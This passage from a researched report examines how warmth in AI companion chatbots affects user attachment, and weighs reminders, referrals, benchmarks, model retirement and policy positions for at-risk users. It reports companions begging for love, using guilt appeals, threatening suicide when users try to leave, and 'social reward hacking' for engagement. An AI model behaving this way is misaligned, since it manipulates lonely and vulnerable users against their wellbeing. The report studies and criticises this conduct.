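Most users will rarely see a reminder that appears only after hours of continuous use. Someone who chats for 20 minutes nine times a day spends three hours with a chatbot without reaching any of these thresholds. California may also have a gap before SB 1119's new safeguards start in July 2027, because SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three-hour rule and Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January.

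More frequent reminders might not work either, because users of companion apps already know they are talking to a machine. The label experiments changed people's beliefs about who had written a reply, but a long-time Replika user learns nothing new from a pop-up and is at most reminded of what they already know.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could even do harm. Someone may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person and won't judge them, so the reminder gives them no reason to stop. It may also make an isolated person feel lonelier by emphasising that their only source of support isn't human. A badly timed reminder could make this worse, such as a pop-up that interrupts someone describing a bereavement.

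This argument is as untested as the case for reminders. Reminders may help some people, such as young children and users who have begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious. In the month-long trial, warm models slightly increased that belief, and regular reminders might slow that increase. Researchers could test the effects of reminders by randomly assigning regular companion-app users to different reminders for several weeks, then measuring their loneliness and separation distress. They should report the results for isolated users separately, because an average could hide harm to them.

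### Referral to other people

A chatbot can comfort a user and also encourage them to talk to someone else. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to do this in October 2025. In its published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them".

The company estimated that the update cut replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. On a set of difficult test conversations, 97% of the new model's replies followed the guidelines, compared with 50% for its predecessor. Clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. But across the company's mental health tests, clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

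These figures describe what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone phoned a friend or became less attached. In the example, ChatGPT refers the user to other people but sounds like an affectionate friend. It writes "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me", offers to be there at any time, and ends with a question that invites the user to continue.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. SB 1119 goes further by requiring companies to take measures against chatbots encouraging children to rely on them emotionally.

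There is good reason to encourage people to follow such advice, since in one trial texting a fellow student relieved loneliness better than texting a chatbot did. But the researchers had found those students a partner, while a chatbot usually suggests "a friend or relative" without knowing whether the user has one. Someone who has just said they have nobody may take the suggestion as a brush-off. It might be more useful for the chatbot to name a local group or help the user write the first message to an old friend. Researchers could measure whether people send the message.

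### Letting users choose the tone

Companies can let users choose how warm an assistant is. OpenAI offers several personalities in ChatGPT and, since December 2025, has let people ask for more or less warmth and enthusiasm. Anyone who wants a brisk assistant can have one without taking comfort away from others.

Letting users choose their own setting may do little to reduce attachment, however. The moderately warm model that caused the most separation distress in the month-long trial was also the most engaging, so many users would probably choose a setting close to the one that makes them most attached. No published trial has let people choose their own setting and followed their attachment over time.

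A low setting also has to last through a long conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that requests from the user weaken written instructions much more than they weaken steering. If the setting is a written instruction, someone who chose it while calm might override it later, when upset, by asking the model to change.

### Scoring models on companionship behaviour

Regulators and companies need a way to check what a model does. In 2025, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face released INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 messages of the kind people send to a companion. They tested Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4, and classified the replies as reinforcing companionship (for example, by flattering the user or presenting the model as a person), maintaining boundaries, or neutral. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, but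 they differed markedly in which boundaries they kept. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results are a poor guide to today's chatbots.

INTIMA scores single replies, so it may miss much of what emerges in longer conversations. In another 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, had a language model play the user in longer conversations and looked for 14 human-like behaviours. Most of these behaviours appeared only after several exchanges. The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to a model, and confirmed that the behaviours they measured predicted how human-like it seemed to them.

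That study connects model behaviour to users' perceptions, but no benchmark yet connects model behaviour to attachment. A model could stop saying "I missed you", score better and remain just as easy to get attached to, because its users still feel understood. To validate a benchmark, researchers would need to score several models, assign people to use them for at least a month, and check whether the models with worse scores cause more separation distress. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models, but its published results cover only the models' replies.

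### Changing or retiring a model

Any reduction in attunement cues could distress users who are already attached to the product, which is the same harm the company hopes to prevent. When Replika removed erotic roleplay overnight as a safety measure, many users felt they had lost a partner.

The simplest precaution is to give notice. China's rules require companies to tell users before closing a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't tell users in advance. Companies must also set safety requirements for upgrades and closures. S. 9051-B and SB 243 contain no rules on withdrawing a model. Li and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of updates that affect safety, so that users know when a chatbot's behaviour has changed.

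Advance notice alone doesn't prevent grief. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement about two weeks beforehand, and many users were still distressed. Their distress might have been worse without the warning, but there was no comparison group to test this.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied what makes losing or leaving an AI companion harder or easier. They searched five Reddit communities for posts about these endings and read about 800 closely. Many users thought of their companion as separate from the software. One described theirs as "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and others tried to move a companion's "essence" to another platform.

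Users who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair it. One wrote of being unable to stop a "cyclical sequence of pain". Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to reach some closure more often, including one whose companion had helped them come out as transgender and who now wanted to live more fully offline. But they may have been readier to move on, so giving everyone a "leave" button might not have the same effect. The paper's summary table also lists repeated repair attempts as common among strongly attached users who had chosen to leave.

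From these posts and from research on grief, the paper derives four design principles:

- Give the relationship a clear ending, so that users aren't left wondering whether the companion still exists.
- Make room for both mourning and moving on.
- Present role-play as practice for human relationships, and mark it clearly as fiction.
- Direct users towards other people.

The researchers illustrate the principles with mock-up screens for a companion that looks like a cloud, because clouds form and disperse. After the user does something such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests that the relationship could end. The companion then says goodbye, telling the user, "the things you practiced here—they leave with you, not with me." Later screens offer a shared ritual with other users and a list of what the user has achieved with other people.

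These are sketches to prompt discussion, and the researchers have not tested them on users. The companion's farewell also speaks as a friend who is being left behind, which is the kind of cue a company may be trying to remove. Some warmth may still be necessary in a farewell. In the month-long trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest model were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

The evidence conflicts on whether an ending should be final. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' findings suggest that hope of recovery can trap people. But when De Freitas and colleagues asked users to imagine that their companion had turned cold, the users expected to mourn less if they could return to the earlier version. In that scenario, returning worked at once, whereas the Reddit users in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study were attempting repairs that kept failing. A company that can restore a model might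 therefore help users by offering to do so, and one that can't should probably say so plainly.

Gradual change involves a similar trade-off. Reducing warmth over several weeks would spare users a sudden loss, but if the company doesn't announce the change, users may sense that something is wrong without knowing what. The next time companies retire a model, they could test which approach is kinder by randomly giving some users one month's notice and others three, or by offering a farewell only to some, and then asking all of them several weeks later how they feel.

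## Whether to limit attunement for at-risk users

The people most likely to be harmed by a bond with a chatbot may also be those it helps most. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) says that socially isolated people may use a chatbot as an unhealthy substitute for human connection, but that for some young people and other vulnerable users it may be the only private or safe outlet they have. Making a chatbot colder towards these users might prevent dependence, or it might take away their main source of comfort.

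The evidence does not point to a single setting for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the findings on AI companions mixed, with effects that seem to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use. There are four main positions on what companies should do:

- Targeted reduction: lower the attunement cues only for users whom the company identifies as at risk.
- A low default: lower the cues for everyone, at least until a user asks for more.
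- A ban on exploitation: keep supportive warmth, but forbid emotional pressure and unstable behaviour.
- User choice: let informed adults set the level themselves.

### Targeted reduction

Reducing the cues only for at-risk users would leave other users' chatbots unchanged. *Perceived AGI* (2026), a paper on designing AI agents that seem to have minds, recommends "reduced-intensity defaults" for vulnerable users. Its author runs a platform for such agents. Some products for people with cognitive impairments already work similarly. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) describes a chat interface that discourages continuous use, which a doctor had recommended to one participant. Caregivers liked such limits because they feared AI would damage already fragile relationships, but users did not always welcome the interruptions.

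*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) provides the best evidence for treating vulnerable users differently. The researchers simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis, and compared them with a simulated healthy adult who approached the chatbots with the same six kinds of intention. The chatbots behaved in more concerning ways with the vulnerable users. However, the audit scored concerning behaviour, not warmth, so it shows that these users need safer replies but not that those replies should be colder.

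The main difficulty is identifying at-risk users. Detectors of rare traits mostly flag people who don't have them, and inferring someone's emotional state from their messages is intrusive even when the inference is correct. The American Psychological Association wants a legal right to "mental privacy" that would cover data from which AI can infer a mental state the person hasn't consciously disclosed. It also wants special safeguards for vulnerable people, but a company would almost certainly have to make such inferences to provide them for adults who haven't said they are vulnerable.

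Using a list of vulnerable groups avoids some of this intrusion but causes other problems. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for older, ill and isolated people could all apply. If the company follows the strictest rule, people with the most troubles get the most restrictions. If it follows the first rule that matches, the protection is arbitrary.

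Familiar risk factors may also fail to identify the people a chatbot affects most. In their trial of Replika, Guingrich and Graziano divided 78 users into a more and a less vulnerable group, based on loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions. The more vulnerable group did not report greater effects on their social lives, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

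Users may also notice when a system treats them as fragile. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions. One described how an OpenAI chatbot's tone changed when a safety system took over and a blue badge appeared: "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." In *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), Ni and Yang argue that abruptly ending an emotional conversation can feel like rejection and discourage people from seeking help again. They illustrate this hypothesis with one user's anonymous post but have not tested it.

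Overriding people's wishes for their own good is paternalism, which is easier to defend when a person's choice is not fully voluntary. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, lists intoxication, ignorance and serious psychological disorders as standard examples, and notes that the philosopher Joel Feinberg would add "a gripping mood, e.g. depression". Because moods pass, this could justify responding differently to someone while they are in despair, but not a permanent setting.

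In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard argue that neither a person's vulnerability nor close knowledge of them makes paternalism less wrong between intimates. If they are right about spouses, a company can hardly justify paternalism towards at-risk users on the grounds that its chatbot knows them unusually well.

Xu and colleagues propose responding to vulnerable situations instead of classifying people. The chatbot would adjust to signs in the conversation, such as rising distress or growing dependence, and the assessment would expire when the situation ended, so nobody would be permanently labeled. But dependence can take weeks to develop, so detecting it would still require some record of earlier conversations, which brings back part of the privacy problem.

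### A low default for everyone

Limiting attunement by default requires no profiling and also protects at-risk users whom a detector would miss. The American Psychological Association comes close to this position. It asks developers to make chatbots less human-like, encourage breaks and limit memory so that users don't get the illusion of a continuous relationship. These recommendations cover all users, with further safeguards for children and vulnerable people.

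One argument for setting attunement low by default is that simulated care is dishonest whoever receives it. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a system that pretends to care is deceptive and therefore problematic, unless the benefits outweigh the deception. The usual reply is that most users know they are talking to a machine. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* (2026) cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's view that an illusion isn't necessarily wrong if people enter into it knowingly, as they do with entertainment.

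The same review describes a different objection. Marchegiani thinks the central problem is the false beliefs that human-like chatbots encourage and their effect on users' autonomy, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. On this view, it isn't enough for users to know the facts at the start if their beliefs change later. In the month-long trial of warm and cold models, warmth made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

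Both versions of the argument apply much better to anthropomorphic cues than to attunement cues in general. "I missed you" is false if the chatbot misses nobody, but "That sounds disheartening" describes the user's situation and can be accurate even if the chatbot feels nothing. Honesty is therefore a reason for a company to stop its chatbot from claiming feelings to any user, but not a reason to stop it from acknowledging what users feel.

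Xu and colleagues argue that a colder system is "differently unsafe", because withdrawing acknowledgement can hurt people whose distress comes from not being believed. They also expect some users to move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

Letting users raise the setting would reduce these risks, but those most attached to a warm chatbot might be the first to raise it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that people in relationships with AI relied more on strategies for steering their companions after damaging model updates. Many would probably do the same if they disliked the default.

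### A ban on exploitation

De Freitas argues that the aim should be "not to prevent attachment, which can be beneficial", but to prevent harmful forms of it. Companies would keep consistent availability, validation and empathic replies, but remove guilt appeals, simulated distress when a user leaves, and role-played restraint such as grabbing the user's wrist. They would also have to avoid abrupt updates and inconsistent responses to crises. An auditor could ask whether any given feature appeals to the user's need for comfort or urge to give care, and whether it supports the user or makes leaving harder.

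This position targets behaviour that few people would defend. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions claimed to need care, begged for love and sometimes started unwanted sexual interactions. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. A company could ban all of this behaviour without knowing anything about the user's mental health.

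It also fits what many companion users want. Some users interviewed by Eom and colleagues supported intervention when a user is suicidal and accepted age limits. One objected to safeguards that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". But the researchers recruited from Reddit communities for companion users, so they probably did not hear from people who quit after serious harm.

The position assumes that attachment to a chatbot is good for people once the manipulation is gone. Muldoon and Parke doubt this in *Cruel companionship* (2025). They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox" in which companies sell relief from loneliness but can earn more when users stay dependent. Constant availability and validation, which De Freitas would keep, also help retain customers. Because the companion has no needs, users can never experience caring for someone who benefits from it.

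A company can profit from something that is good for its customers, so the business model alone doesn't prove harm. Muldoon and Parke also exclude general assistants from their argument, because the financial incentives differ. The month-long trial is a stronger reason for doubt, because the researchers had no subscriptions to sell, yet their warm models increased separation distress without improving wellbeing. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest that some harms may come from the digital nature of companions as well as from badly chosen training goals. If so, a ban on exploitation would prevent the worst conduct but do little about less obvious kinds of dependence.

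### User choice

Adults are free to enter many one-sided relationships, and some philosophers think that a bond with an AI can involve real love even though the AI doesn't return it. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, describe this view but argue that people can't be friends with AI agents. Someone could agree with them about friendship and still think that adults should decide for themselves whether to form such bonds. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees disliked people assuming "that I have a certain pathology and I need to be somehow rescued".

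*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) supports a limited version of this position. Users should keep meaningful control over how deep and intense the relationship becomes, but developers should accept a duty of care towards users who become invested and avoid behaviour that fosters excessive dependence. This is close to combining user choice with a ban on exploitation.

The strongest objection is that the product helps create the preference. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually treat what users want as fixed and independent of the system. In a long relationship, the system changes both what users want and how they judge it. The paper calls one result "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to obtain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings,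 in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. The paper quotes a blogger who fell in love with an AI character after hours of chatting and wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked."

Kirk and Gabriel's paper describes the resulting conflicts as ones within a single person, who may have to weigh comfort now against growth later, the benefit of the AI's influence against making their own decisions, and its company against relationships with other people. Asking users what they want today resolves only part of these conflicts. In the month-long trial, people who had talked to warm models were more interested in future AI companionship, so their answers partly reflected which model the researchers had given them.

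A preference that an assistant has helped shape is weaker evidence of consent, but it is still evidence. Friends, cities and music also change what people want, and most people would say that someone who came to love jazz chose it. It matters more whether people would still endorse the influence once they understood it. Companion marketing can work against such reflection. Muldoon and Parke found that the company behind Replika had aimed advertisements at lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

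Understanding the influence doesn't necessarily free people from it, though. One participant in Eom and colleagues' study said of being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Some people in this position may have decided the comfort is worth it, while others may want to cut down and find they can't. A company could ask users, preferably when they are calm, whether they are happy with how much they rely on the chatbot, and let them set a limit that takes a day to undo.

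Even Xu and colleagues, who oppose sorting adults into vulnerable groups, make an exception for minors. A chatbot may shape a child's expectations of relationships before the child can question them. The conversation may show no sign of this, so age may be the only warning.

### Recognising distress without expressing affection

All four positions are easier to apply if a company separates recognising a user's state ("You sound frightened") from expressing affection ("I care about you so much") or need ("Please stay, I'd be lonely without you"). To reply safely to a person in distress, a chatbot has to recognise the distress so that it can ask about danger or suggest suitable help, but it doesn't have to express affection or need.

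Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, come closest to testing this separation. They showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In the "relational" version, the chatbot wrote, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the "transparent" version, it said that AI doesn't have feelings but wrote, "It makes sense to feel left out when ideas aren't acknowledged." The table gives the adolescents' average ratings on five-point scales.

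| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Removing the affection reduced closeness more than it reduced anything else, which is what a designer worried about attachment would want. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two versions similarly helpful, but the gap in average helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, so the cooler style may have made the chatbot somewhat less helpful. The transparent chatbot also avoided "I" and talked about students in general, which may have made it seem impersonal. Nobody tested a reply that was personal and specific but claimed no affection.

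Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent one or liked both. This could mean that affectionate chatbots attract the adolescents most likely to become dependent, or that these adolescents have the greatest need for kindness. The participants only read the conversations, so the study can't show whether either style would have led to a bond.

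Chatbots differ widely in how long they keep suggesting outside help to a suicidal user who refuses it. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot suggested help at first, but the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

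Chatbots that gave up sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). In one conversation, the user declined a helpline and Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The same reply asked about the user's safety, which is recognition, but it could have asked without making a commitment to stay. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot, but it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject.

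A chatbot could avoid both failings by asking what makes it hard to call someone, as suicide prevention training teaches people to do. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help did this. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) similarly found that repeating a refusal word for word stalls the conversation. It recommends acknowledging the user's view and offering a next step. Nepal and colleagues used the same scripted refusals throughout and tested the models without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may have, so real conversations could go differently.

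Separating recognition from affection therefore removes much of the supposed conflict between safety and restraint. A company can make a chatbot that is safe for someone in distress and doesn't encourage attachment, without making it either affectionate or cold.

But recognition can itself create attachment, because it helps people feel understood. Xu and colleagues argue that "I understand, and I am here" and "That sounds difficult; here are some options" could do the same harm if both are available without limit. Even if a chatbot never claims to care, a user might return to it every night because it responds to things that nobody else notices.

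The boundary is also hard to draw in ordinary language. Ni and Yang want chatbots to explain their limits, validate the user and offer choices instead of ending a conversation abruptly. One sample line is "Let's take this step together within what's safe for both of us." This may soften a refusal, but it also suggests that the chatbot has its own safety to protect. "I'm here" could mean that the service is available or that a companion is present, and a lonely person may hear the second meaning whatever the designer intended.

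### Two cases

The four positions give different advice for two hypothetical users of a general assistant. One is a 16-year-old who changed schools in September, eats lunch alone and writes to the assistant every evening: "You're the only one who gets it." The other is a 70-year-old man whose wife died two months ago. He has talked to the assistant daily since her illness and has told it her name, her recipes and how they met.

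| Position | The 16-year-old | The widower |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted reduction | Lower the cues because of age, and perhaps further because of isolation | Lower the cues if the system detects grief and heavy use |
| Low default | Use the same restrained style from the first day | Replace the familiar style with a restrained one, unless he changes it back |
| Ban on exploitation | Keep validation and availability, with no pleas or guilt | Keep the familiar style and memories, and avoid sudden changes |
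| User choice | Let a parent or the law set limits | Let him decide, once he understands the risks |

For the 16-year-old, all sides nearly agree that the assistant should not express love or need. Supporters of user choice can accept this because their argument concerns informed adults. The disagreement is over how much the assistant should acknowledge the teenager's feelings. An assistant set to very low attunement might give advice about making friends without acknowledging how lonely the lunches are, and the teenager could feel that, once again, no one is listening. It would be better for the assistant to acknowledge the loneliness, ask whether anything worse is going on, and help with one small step, such as a message to a classmate or a teacher.

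Leaving the choice to parents works only if home is safe. The American Psychological Association notes that some young people turn to chatbots because their home is unsafe or they have no adult they trust. If a parent is the problem, a setting that only the parent can change may cut the teenager off from support. Every version would therefore need to include a way to reach help outside the family.

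The positions disagree much more about the widower. Targeted reduction would make the assistant colder to him because he is bereaved, just when he most wants company. His grief might count as a gripping mood in Feinberg's sense, but a sad man can still judge whether a conversation comforts him. Daily use two months after a death is weak evidence of harm. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* found that grieving users mainly sought comfort and a temporary break from grief, and one had created a chatbot of a late girlfriend. The widower's assistant offers a more modest comfort, since it remembers his wife but does not imitate her.

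Changing the assistant now could feel like a second loss, even if the company applied the change to everyone and never identified him as vulnerable. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes a provider's power to rewrite a relationship without the user's agreement. A ban on exploitation and user choice both favour leaving the assistant mostly as it is. But they depend on different conditions if he starts to turn down his daughter's invitations so that he can stay in and talk to the assistant. Respecting user choice would mean accepting this if he understood what he was doing, while a ban on exploitation would rule nothing out unless the assistant had encouraged him to stay.

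A doctor or bereavement counsellor may be better placed than the company to raise the matter, and could do so without software profiling his messages. The American Psychological Association advises clinicians to ask about chatbot use. In its survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, reported in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* (2026), 35% had patients who used AI as an additional therapist. The assistant could also ask him now and then whether he is happy with how much they talk, and mention the daughter when he brings her up.

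If he asks whether the assistant misses his wife too, it can honestly answer that it can't miss anyone, then mention something he has said about her that explains why the evenings are hard. This may comfort him if the assistant has always answered this way, but if it has told him for months that it misses her, he loses the belief that it does. It is therefore much easier to offer recognition without affection to a new user, such as the teenager on the first evening, than to introduce it after a bond has formed.
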